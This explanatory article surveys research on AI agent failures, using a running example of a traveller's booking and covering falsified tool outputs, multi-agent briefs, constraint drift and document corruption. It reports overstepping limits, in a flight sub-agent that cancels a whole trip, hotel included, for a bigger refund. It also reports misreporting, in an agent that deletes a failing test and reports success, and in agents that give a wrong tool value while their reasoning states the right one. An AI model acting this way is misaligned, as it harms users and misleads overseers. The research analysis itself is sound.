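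One mistake in these runs closely resembles the refund in the wrong currency. When asked how many orders were "above 24734", Granite and Maverick sometimes compared that number with each order's ID instead of its amount. Both columns contain numbers, so the query ran and returned a believable count. Maverick made this mistake in 12 of its 28 failures on the spreadsheet task and in both of its failures on a database task. Roig suspects that models rarely see such uneven amounts of money in training, but didn't test this.

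Not calling a tool could be just as damaging. Granite failed all 30 runs of a task that asked for the number of customers in a spreadsheet and their average age, because it read the file and estimated the answers instead of running the Python tool. It did better on the database tasks, which Roig intended to be about as difficult, perhaps because it had tools made for databases.

These runs are more useful as a catalogue of mistakes than as a measure of how often they happen. Roig is the study's only author and works for Kamiwaza, the company behind the benchmark. The models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning. The scoring was so strict that three of DeepSeek's runs failed only because it dropped the full stops at the ends of the extracted lines. The results do suggest that training can reduce these mistakes. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, while the earlier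 DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%.

### When a wrong result looks normal

A model can make the right tool call and still get a wrong result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools and tested how 14 models responded. The adoption rate is the share of cases with false tool output in which the agent repeated the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only tasks the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

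| Tool | What the researchers altered | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | They replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarises documents | They replaced one main claim with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | They multiplied or divided each number by up to 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

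Models are often sensible to trust a search over their own memory, because facts such as who is chancellor of Germany may have changed since their training. The researchers also used the same false answer throughout each question, so a second search would probably have repeated the error. But neither reason excuses mistakes about facts that never change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

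Arithmetic is an even clearer case, because the answer doesn't depend on recent information. The four GPT models solved between 85% and 94% of the problems without a tool. When the tool returned a wrong number, they repeated it on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve themselves. Models were much less likely to accept the same wrong output when the user supplied it than when a tool returned it, so part of the problem seems to be that they rely too much on tools.

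In some runs, the agent questioned the result in its reasoning and even stated the correct value there, but gave the wrong one in its final answer without a warning. Similarly, Zhu and Yuan found that models could often state a standing instruction correctly just after breaking it.

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive versions. Yang and colleagues also gave some of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, with override rates between 33% and 40%. They did better than the other models' average, but the problem isn't limited to small models.

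### Silent failures in a working system

Yang and colleagues planted their errors, whereas *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures that arose over eight weeks of ordinary use of a personal assistant. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's phone. In each case, something was broken while every automated check passed. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

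Wu sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The operating system or another program behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 |
| One layer of software hid an error or removed the details | 5 |
| The system turned an error or unrelated text into false content | 4 |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself broken | 8 |

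Most of these could happen in any software. Language models add something new in the fourth group, although a simple fallback program, rather than a model, produced the false content in one of its incidents.

In one case, a single malformed character in a web page cut short a request to the model, and the server returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the channel that another program was reading as data. The next model received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of a summary of the owner's notes. Asked to find common themes, it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that didn't exist, which the assistant sent to its owner as a routine report. Wu fixed the problem mainly by sending log messages to a separate channel.

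In another incident, a valid call meant something the agent did not intend. After finishing a task, the agent saved its notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It treated this as an ordinary file name, but the surrounding software reserved it. If the file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code whenever nothing needed attention, and then removed that code from outgoing messages. The owner got no answer to any message for 13 hours. The call had the right format and succeeded, and no part of the software malfunctioned.

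People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. The tests may still have been useful, because any problem they caught early would not have become a silent failure and entered the collection. The study covers only one system, and its sole author built and runs that system. Claude helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. The figures therefore can't establish how common such failures are elsewhere, but the individual cases are detailed enough to show how they happen.

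A more careful model might have recognised the error messages that led to the invented crisis, because they were in its input. Other tool results contain no sign of an error. In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. The same block affected the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the assistant's software recorded as normal. Wu later changed the tools to report "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

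## What is lost when work is handed to sub-agents

An orchestrator sends a sub-agent a brief written in prose and gets prose back. A tool such as refund_booking can require a currency, but a brief has no required fields, so no format check will catch a brief that omits the most important condition.

### How the hotel drops out

In the first version of the traveller's story, the orchestrator left the hotel out of its brief. She can also lose the room when the orchestrator understands her request. Suppose it reads the whole conversation and correctly plans to cancel the flights and the transfer but keep the hotel. It then writes a brief for each cancellation. Keeping the hotel requires no work, so neither brief mentions it.

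| Step | Text passed on | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator briefs the flight agent | "Cancel both flights on trip TR-208 and get the largest refund." | The hotel must stay booked |
| Flight agent reports | "Both flights cancelled, full refund." | It cancelled the whole trip, because only a cancelled package earns a full refund |
| Orchestrator briefs the transfer agent | "Cancel the airport transfer on trip TR-208." | The flight agent has already cancelled everything |
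| Transfer agent reports | "The transfer is cancelled." | The transfer was already cancelled when it looked |
| Orchestrator answers the traveller | "Your flights and transfer are cancelled, and the hotel is still booked." | No agent checked the hotel |

The flight agent's brief set no limit on what it could do to get the largest refund, so it assumed there was none. The transfer agent found the only clue that something had gone wrong, but its job was to get the transfer cancelled, and it did. The orchestrator then combined two true reports and, because neither mentioned the hotel, assumed that nothing had changed. Every agent followed its instructions, but the message to the traveller contained the first false statement in the exchange.

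In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "deficient theory of mind" for agents that work from wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. Here the orchestrator assumed that the flight agent would handle only flights. More suspicion of the reports might not have helped, because neither contains a false claim.

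Copying the hotel condition into every brief would have saved the room, but the orchestrator would first have had to infer that a brief about flights could affect the hotel.

### What researchers find in failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks. Expert annotators read 150 traces, which are complete records of runs, and derived 14 kinds of failure from them, which they sorted into three groups.

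They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88, which corresponds to agreeing on 94% of labels if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. A language model then labelled most of the 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the experts was lower, at a kappa of 0.77.

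| Group of failures | Share in the full collection | Share in a subset of 210 traces |
|---|---|---|
| System design, such as unclear tasks or roles | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents, such as withheld information | 32.3% | 36.9% |
| Verification, such as missing or inadequate checks | 23.5% | 21.3% |

In one example, an agent responsible for a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it on to the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and the login failed.

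These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often multi-agent systems fail. They also depend on how an annotator classifies each failure. The lost hotel could count as a design failure because the brief was incomplete, as misalignment because the transfer agent didn't mention what it had seen, or as a verification failure because no agent checked the booking. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run for this reason, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapses do no harm.

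*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found anything substantial. In another case, a correct minority view disappeared when agents criticised each other's views. Someone who read only the final answer could not have noticed either problem.

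Cemri and colleagues also tried repairs. These raised success rates, but they concluded that the failures they had identified would need more complex solutions.

### When several agents beat one

A catalogue of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison with nine models and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the prompts, the tools and the total computing budget the same and changed how the agents worked together. Besides a single agent, they tested four arrangements:

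- independent agents, whose outputs a final step joins without comparing them
- an orchestrator with sub-agents
- equals who debate and reach a consensus
- a hybrid, in which an orchestrator's sub-agents also talk to each other

The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change under two of the arrangements.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
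|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The financial questions divide easily because one sub-agent can read a company's official filings while another reads the news, and neither needs the other's results. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the item. When the same task was split up, the orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The first two jobs added messages and used up budget without adding information.

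Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. From it they derive a threshold of about 45%: if a single agent already succeeds more often than that, extra agents tend to do harm. In the model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

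The threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the crossing point anywhere from z = −0.31 to z = 0.66. The evidence for the second number is only suggestive after correction for the many effects tested. The rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. But debating agents gained 5.6% on workplace tasks, where the single agent scored well above the threshold, and an orchestrator lost 19.2% on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below it. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to explain the extremes better, since the financial and Minecraft tasks had opposite results despite almost identical complexity scores of 0.41 and 0.42.

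Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused within runs. They can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and orchestrated agents failed 1.01 times as often. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measures. It is still plausible that orchestration amplifies errors less, since an orchestrator that compares reports can catch contradictions that would remain if the reports were only joined together.

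One finding seems to contradict the hotel story. Kim and colleagues counted cases of context omission, in which an agent failed to use a needed fact that had already come up. The baseline rate was 15.8% to 25.2%, and independent agents were about the same at 24.1%. With an orchestrator, the rate fell to 8.3%. So an orchestrator can recover facts as well as lose them, at least when it has them and checks the reports against them. But in the study's formal definition, every agent's history begins with the original task specification. The flight agent started with only a brief, so the experiment may be weak evidence about conditions that a brief leaves out.

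### Constraint drift

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines constraint drift as the loss of a safety-critical constraint's practical force as work passes between agents, memories and tools. A constraint has force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the authority the agent acts under, can be checked against the effects of the action, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision afterwards. It can lose any of these properties while its text survives somewhere in the system. The traveller's hotel booking is an example, since the orchestrator still had her exact words when the flight agent cancelled the room.

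Li and colleagues distinguish five modes, with examples from coding. The last column applies them to the trip.

| Mode | In a coding agent | In the traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | "Keep the hotel" becomes "keep the hotel if possible" |
| Authority drift | Permission to inspect becomes permission to edit live settings | Permission to cancel flights becomes permission to cancel the trip |
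| Information-flow drift | A secret key enters an internal message | Her brother's details reach an agent that only handles flights |
| Accountability drift | The log records a deletion but not what authorised it | The log records a cancelled trip but not the reason |
| Utility-induced drift | The agent deletes a failing test and reports success | The agent gives up the room for a larger refund |

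This is a position paper, and its modes are meant for diagnosing where a constraint failed. Li and colleagues did not measure how often each mode occurs. They say that the list is incomplete and that the modes overlap. The flight agent's call, for example, fits both authority drift and utility-induced drift.

In their one empirical study, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private information. Forbidden information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output cut the first figure to 2.9% but left the second unchanged. This is good evidence that checking the final output misses much of what agents do before it, but the figures don't measure the rate of constraint drift, because they cover only one kind of violation. Li and colleagues propose storing critical constraints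 as data that software checks before an agent acts, which resembles the lock on the hotel booking.

### Cognition and Anthropic in 2025

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advises developers against splitting work among agents that run in parallel. Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, an orchestrator divides the task of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird between two sub-agents. One misreads its brief and makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., the other makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the orchestrator has to combine the two.

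Yan argues that giving both sub-agents the original request is not enough, because earlier messages and tool results also affect what the request means. His first principle is therefore to share full traces. His second is that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict even when every agent has the same information. Suppose the traveller asks to move her trip to "next weekend", and two sub-agents receive the entire conversation. One books a cheap flight that lands on Saturday morning, while the other reserves a room from Friday night. Her request left the day of arrival open, so either choice was reasonable, but neither sub-agent could see what the other had chosen. Yan recommends a single agent that works through the task in order, with a separate model to compress the history of very long tasks.

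The next day, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans a search and sends out sub-agents to look for information in parallel. In a passage quoted in the Arize community, Anthropic reports that this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. According to the same passage, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

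Much of that gain may come from the larger token budget. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. When Kim and colleagues gave both designs the same budget, an orchestrator improved web research by only 0.2%. This suggests that sub-agents are useful in research partly because they are a practical way to use more tokens than one context window can hold, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's result because the models and tests were different.

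The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic also warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) reconciled the two posts by observing that systems that mainly read are easier to build than those that write. All three companies have a commercial interest, since Cognition sells a coding agent, Anthropic sells its models and the research feature, and LangChain sells software for building agents. Yan's post contains no measurements, and Anthropic's test is internal, so neither is strong evidence on its own. The independent evidence on coding is consistent with both posts, but the effect is small. In Kim and colleagues' tests, every multi-agent arrangement did slightly to moderately worse than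 one agent at fixing software, and each configuration was tested on only 20 problems.

### What they have said since

Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. According to its January 2026 guidance, quoted in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (panicdev, 2026), some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. Multi-agent systems usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent (Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*). The guidance still recommends several agents when irrelevant material clutters the context, when tasks can run in parallel, or when the work is specialised (AI Tech Publishing, *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems*). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* advised teams to start with the simplest pattern that could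 work.

Cognition has become more open to multi-agent systems. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some designs now work in practice, as long as only one agent makes changes and the others advise it. He still sees little real use of agents that write in parallel.

One of the successful designs is a reviewer that checks Devin's code. By Cognition's own figures, it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, although Yan had earlier advised sharing everything. He argues that a reviewer with a short, clean context notices more and can question a bad instruction from the user, but he gives no corresponding figures for a reviewer that shares the context. The coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which findings to act on. In the traveller's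 case, a reviewer looking only at the database would see a cancelled room but would need the conversation to know that the cancellation was a mistake.

Devin can also manage other Devins, and Yan describes some of the same problems that made the traveller lose her hotel. Managers acted as if they shared information with their sub-agents when they didn't. They wrote overly detailed instructions with little context about the code. Sub-agents didn't pass on discoveries that other sub-agents needed, which Yan attributes to a lack of training in settings that required it. Cognition has worked on all of these problems and is still improving the results.

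Anthropic's research design suits questions that divide into separate searches, especially when the material exceeds one context window. Yan's single writer suits work where one change limits the next, such as most programming and most changes to a booking. The traveller's request contains both kinds of work. Three sub-agents could look up the refund rules for the flights, the transfer and the hotel at the same time, and one agent with the whole conversation could then do the cancelling.

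Restricting which agents can cancel bookings also reduces the number of briefs that have to be right. Suppose each brief has a 95% chance of including the condition about the hotel, independently of the others. If four sub-agents can cancel, the chance that all four of their briefs include the condition is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If only one agent can cancel, and it has read the traveller's own message, it doesn't depend on a brief.

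The agent with the conversation still depends on the reports it receives. If the flight agent can only look things up, it might report, "A full refund is available if we cancel the whole package", and the agent with the conversation would refuse. If the flight agent shortens this to "A full refund is available", the agent with the conversation might accept and cancel the hotel too.

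## How errors build up when a document is edited again and again

Suppose the traveller keeps her plans in a file and asks the agent to update it every few days. Each update starts a new session, so the agent reads the file but none of the earlier conversations. One line says, "Hotel, 4 nights, for my brother, don't cancel". When she asks the agent to sort the bookings by date, it also shortens that line to "Hotel, 4 nights". In the next session, the agent has no sign that anything is missing, whereas in one long conversation it might still have found her original message further up.

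*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document stays intact after repeated editing. Its test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

### Sending a document out and back

Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and preparing one for each of 2,125 edit tasks would take experts a long time. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by using pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one example, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it merges those files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers only have to compare the final version with the original.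 The method comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back.

Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't need, such as Hack Club's reimbursement policy. In the main experiment, 19 models each made ten round trips per environment, or 20 interactions. If an environment ran out of pairs, the cycle started again in a new order.

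The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each domain. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. To check that the programs were sensitive enough, the researchers deleted known portions of a document and confirmed that the score fell at least in proportion.

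A model that ignored both instructions and returned the file unchanged would still score 100. GPT 5.4 checked 12,409 edits for this problem and judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them. About one edit in six was only partial. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### After twenty interactions

The final scores ranged from 10.0 for GPT 5 Nano to 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of about 50. The three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, averaged 75, a loss of about 25 points. These figures may be too low for the best models of late 2026, because the newest model tested dates from March 2026 and scores had been rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 14.7.

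Python was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. Gemini, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. One commenter in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the study, wondered whether the result was an artifact of how the test scores Python. That is possible, but the result also fits a broader pattern. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 preserved repetitive and number-heavy documents better than ordinary prose of the kind in the traveller's note about her brother. It averaged 97.3 in science and engineering and 89.9 in everyday domains.

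Stronger models also did a different kind of damage. For 38 domains, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, and split the loss into two parts:

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Coverage is the number of elements remaining as a share of the original number. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 20. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Corruption is harder to notice than deletion because a ledger with wrong amounts still looks complete.

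A loss of 25 points doesn't show how much of a document was corrupted, or how often. A recipe that loses all its tips and nothing else scores 80, whether the tips took up one line or half the page. One wrong quantity can also lower the score by far more than its share of the text. The scores therefore don't support the paper's description of the loss as corrupting 25% of a document's content, or the report in IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* that top models corrupted data about a quarter of the time.

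The pairs of edits are also unusual work. Someone who splits a ledger by category rarely wants it merged again straight away, and the score can't show which of the two edits did the damage. Because each edit needs an exact inverse, the benchmark leaves out many common requests, such as improving the style of a letter. Nobody checks the document between sessions, either. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after the paper had attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task success. It adds that products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such products, so it has an interest in that reading, but the original paper had already warned against taking the absolute scores out of context. The scores are good evidence that unchecked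 rewriting damages documents, but they don't reliably indicate how much damage an ordinary user should expect.

### How the losses compound

If every round trip kept the same share r of what it received, n round trips would keep rⁿ. Gemini scored 96.8 after its first round trip. At a constant rate it would score about 72 after ten (0.968¹⁰), but it scored 80.9. The table shows the same calculation for other models.

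| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 31 | 49.5 |

All 19 models finished with higher scores than a constant rate of loss would predict, so their losses slowed over time. Gemini stayed close to a constant rate for the first 12 interactions (82 predicted, 83.9 measured) but lost only 3 points in the last eight.

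One likely reason is that documents differ widely in how much they lose, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% of what remains in every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average is then 96.8 after one round trip and 81 after ten, close to Gemini's result, even though the affected documents keep losing at the same rate.

Losses in the recorded runs do look uneven. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures made up 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Gemini had at least one in 38% of its runs, and those runs lost about 50 points each to critical failures. So a user who gave Gemini a document would most likely get it back in good condition, but there would be a substantial chance of serious damage. A few clean edits at the start would be weak evidence that the next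 one was safe.

The other likely reason is that the test repeats its edits. An environment has about seven pairs of edits on average, so most runs start repeating them after about 14 interactions, around the point where Gemini's losses level off. In a side experiment, GPT 5.4 scored 66.9 after ten round trips with varied edits, but 87.1 when every round trip used the same pair. Repeating an edit may do no further damage. For example, once the cents in a ledger have been rounded off, the same edit can't remove them again. Laban and colleagues suspect that losses would have been greater if no edit had repeated, and people's requests in real work probably vary more than the test's do.

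In runs of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score kept falling as edits were repeated, to 72.9 after 20 interactions, 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

### Two models that start level

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip, but Kimi finished almost 16 points ahead. The failure counts show when their scores diverged. The middle rows of the table, calculated from the published totals, give the share of runs that had their first critical failure in each round trip, out of the runs that had none before it.

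| | GPT 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 2 interactions | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| First critical failure in round trip 1 | 15% | 19% |
| In round trip 2 | 17% | 9% |
| In round trip 3 | 18% | 10% |
| In round trip 4 | 15% | 14% |
| Score after 6 interactions | 71.6 | 83.0 |
| Score after 20 interactions | 48.3 | 64.1 |

Most of the gap opened in the second and third round trips, when GPT 5 kept failing at about the same rate while Kimi's rate fell by about half. GPT 5's critical failures also did more damage. Runs with at least one lost about 71 points to them, compared with about 61 for Kimi.

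A test that stopped after two interactions would have rated Kimi and GPT 5 equal. The study doesn't explain why Kimi's rate fell. Its early failures may have been concentrated in documents it handled badly from the start, leaving easier ones for later. Or GPT 5 may have had more trouble with files it had already altered. The first round trip also tests only one of an environment's pairs of edits, so two models can match on it and still differ on the rest.

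### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To test the effect of length, the researchers cut five documents to sizes between about 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at every size. After two interactions, it scored 97.3 on the shortest versions and 90.1 on the longest. After 20, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and about 3.6 after 20.

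The gap between shorter and longer documents widens with repeated editing, and Laban and colleagues say that the harm from length snowballs. But the gap would widen even if each group's score kept falling at its first-round rate. After 20 interactions, the scores would be about 76 for the shorter documents and 35 for the longer ones, a gap of 41 points, compared with the measured gap of 31.5. These figures are rough because there were only five documents at each size.

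Removing the irrelevant files made little difference at first. GPT 5.4's score after two interactions rose from 94.3 to 94.7, and GPT 4.1's fell slightly. After 20 interactions, all four models tested scored 3 to 8 points higher without the files. A developer who measured only the first edit or two could easily conclude that the extra files were harmless.

### Tools that still rewrite the whole file

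In the main experiment, the model received every file as text and had to write out the new version in full, including the parts that should stay the same. All four GPT models that were also tested with a simple harness did worse with it, even though its tools let them read, write and delete files and run Python code, which can move a ledger entry without retyping it. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4.

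Willison objected in the Hacker News discussion that reading a file and writing it back is the same risky process with an extra step. He pointed out that modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert specific text. These commands leave the rest of the file unchanged, which prevents this kind of accidental damage there. The models could have written Python code to do the same, but often didn't. GPT 4.1 used code alone for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%.

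His objection is convincing about the harness, which the paper itself says was not state of the art. The result doesn't show that a well-designed coding agent would do as badly. But targeted replacement helps most when the change is small, and many of the test's edits affect the whole document. Splitting a ledger by category means deciding where every entry belongs, and an agent can move an entry without altering it and still put it in the wrong file. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying than on local changes to text, although these effects were small.

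### The telephone game

Earlier studies had models rewrite texts in long chains, like the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses chains of up to 100 translations from English into another language and back. It tests mainly two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on short news articles, book summaries and film scripts.

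One article was about a lorry driver's fine after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. These are the main changes as Llama translated it into Thai and back:

| Round trip | What the text reports |
|---|---|
| 2 | The load is a single slab, and the car is damaged |
| 10 | A bus gets a fine of $50,000 after a rock falls off it |
| 50 | The bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it, and there is an explosion |
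| 100 | A small car gets the compensation |

The fined driver becomes a compensated car over several steps. By the tenth round trip, the value of the car has become the amount of the fine, and a later translator cannot correct the error from the text it receives.

To measure such losses, Mohamed and colleagues had another model split each version into claims and check them against the original. Texts lost facts several times faster when translated through Thai than through French. A chain that mixed both models did worse than either model alone in French, but in Thai it did better than one and worse than the other. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. The Thai results partly reflect how poorly small models handle Thai, so they are weak evidence of how fast a strong model would distort an English file.

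Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, asked whether texts change in a consistent direction. Their models rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it 50 times in a row, and they measured its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is close to 1 and I is close to 0, texts end up about where they started. If s is close to 0, they all end up near I. Perez and colleagues call such an end point an attractor. For example, with I = 300 characters and s = 0.4, a text of 1,000 characters ends at 700, one of 200 ends at 380, and one of 500 stays at 500.

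Attractors were stronger for more open-ended instructions, and for toxicity than for length. The texts after many steps often differed significantly from those after one step, much as GPT 5 and Kimi diverged only after their first round trip. But a text can keep its tone and length while losing a crucial fact, so these measurements don't show whether a condition like the traveller's would remain in the text.

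*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that telling agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", as an earlier telephone-game study did, may make the message look more stable than it would otherwise be. Its own experiment compares that instruction with a plain request to relay the message, using chains of 15 agents. The traveller's request to sort her bookings by date resembles the plain request, because she wouldn't think to add that the wording should otherwise stay the same.

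## When person and agent divide the world into different concepts

Even if every word of the traveller's instructions reaches the agent intact, the agent may apply some words to different things than she does, as it did with "trip". The instruction then seems clear to both of them, so neither has a reason to ask about it.

An agent's concept of a trip is the rule that best describes what it treats as a trip when it acts. This definition doesn't require a view on whether the agent understands anything. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the term "operational semantics" for a similar idea, the way a model changes its behaviour when a phrase appears in its prompt.

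The traveller's reaction to a bad result can help to tell an ontology mismatch from other failures:

| Failure | Example | Her reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | She asks to cancel "the Friday flight" but has two | "I see why you picked the other one" |
| Underspecification | She doesn't mention whether she would accept credit | "I should have told you" |
| Plain error | The agent enters 410 euros for a fare in dollars | "That's the wrong currency" |
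| Ontology mismatch | The agent cancels everything in TR-208 | "I told you exactly what I wanted" |

The wrong currency is a mistake according to the agent's own records, but cancelling all of TR-208 is correct if "trip" means everything the database groups under that number. *Alignment Games* (2026) calls differences like this "conceptual misalignment" and notes that neither interpretation has to be wrong. The company's accountants probably find it useful to group everything a customer bought.

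Real cases are often harder to classify. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) sorts misaligned tool calls by whether the agent chose the wrong tool, filled in the wrong parameters or misinterpreted the request. In its example of misinterpretation, an agent took an instruction about overdue tickets as permission to pay them, although the user might have wanted it to reject them, send a notification or ask for confirmation. This looks more like underspecification than a mismatch of concepts, because the user had not said what to do with the tickets.

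### Four forms of mismatch

The person and the agent may draw the boundary of a category in different places, as with refunds and travel credit. To find such differences, Jones and colleagues built a thesaurus for each model, grouping phrases that changed its output in similar ways, and compared it with a thesaurus made by people. When they asked Mistral 7B to make a text "witty", its edits became more "harassing", and when they asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" articles, it wrote "dishonest" ones. Both models are small and were old by 2026, but the examples show how a model can connect a harmless word with behaviour that the user would never have meant by it.

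The person and the agent may also have different rules for what counts as one thing. Suppose the traveller makes three journeys in a year. The database has five trip records for her, because she rebooked one journey after a strike and booked the flights and hotel separately for another. If she asks how many trips she took, an agent that counts the records correctly will still answer five, when the answer she wants is three.

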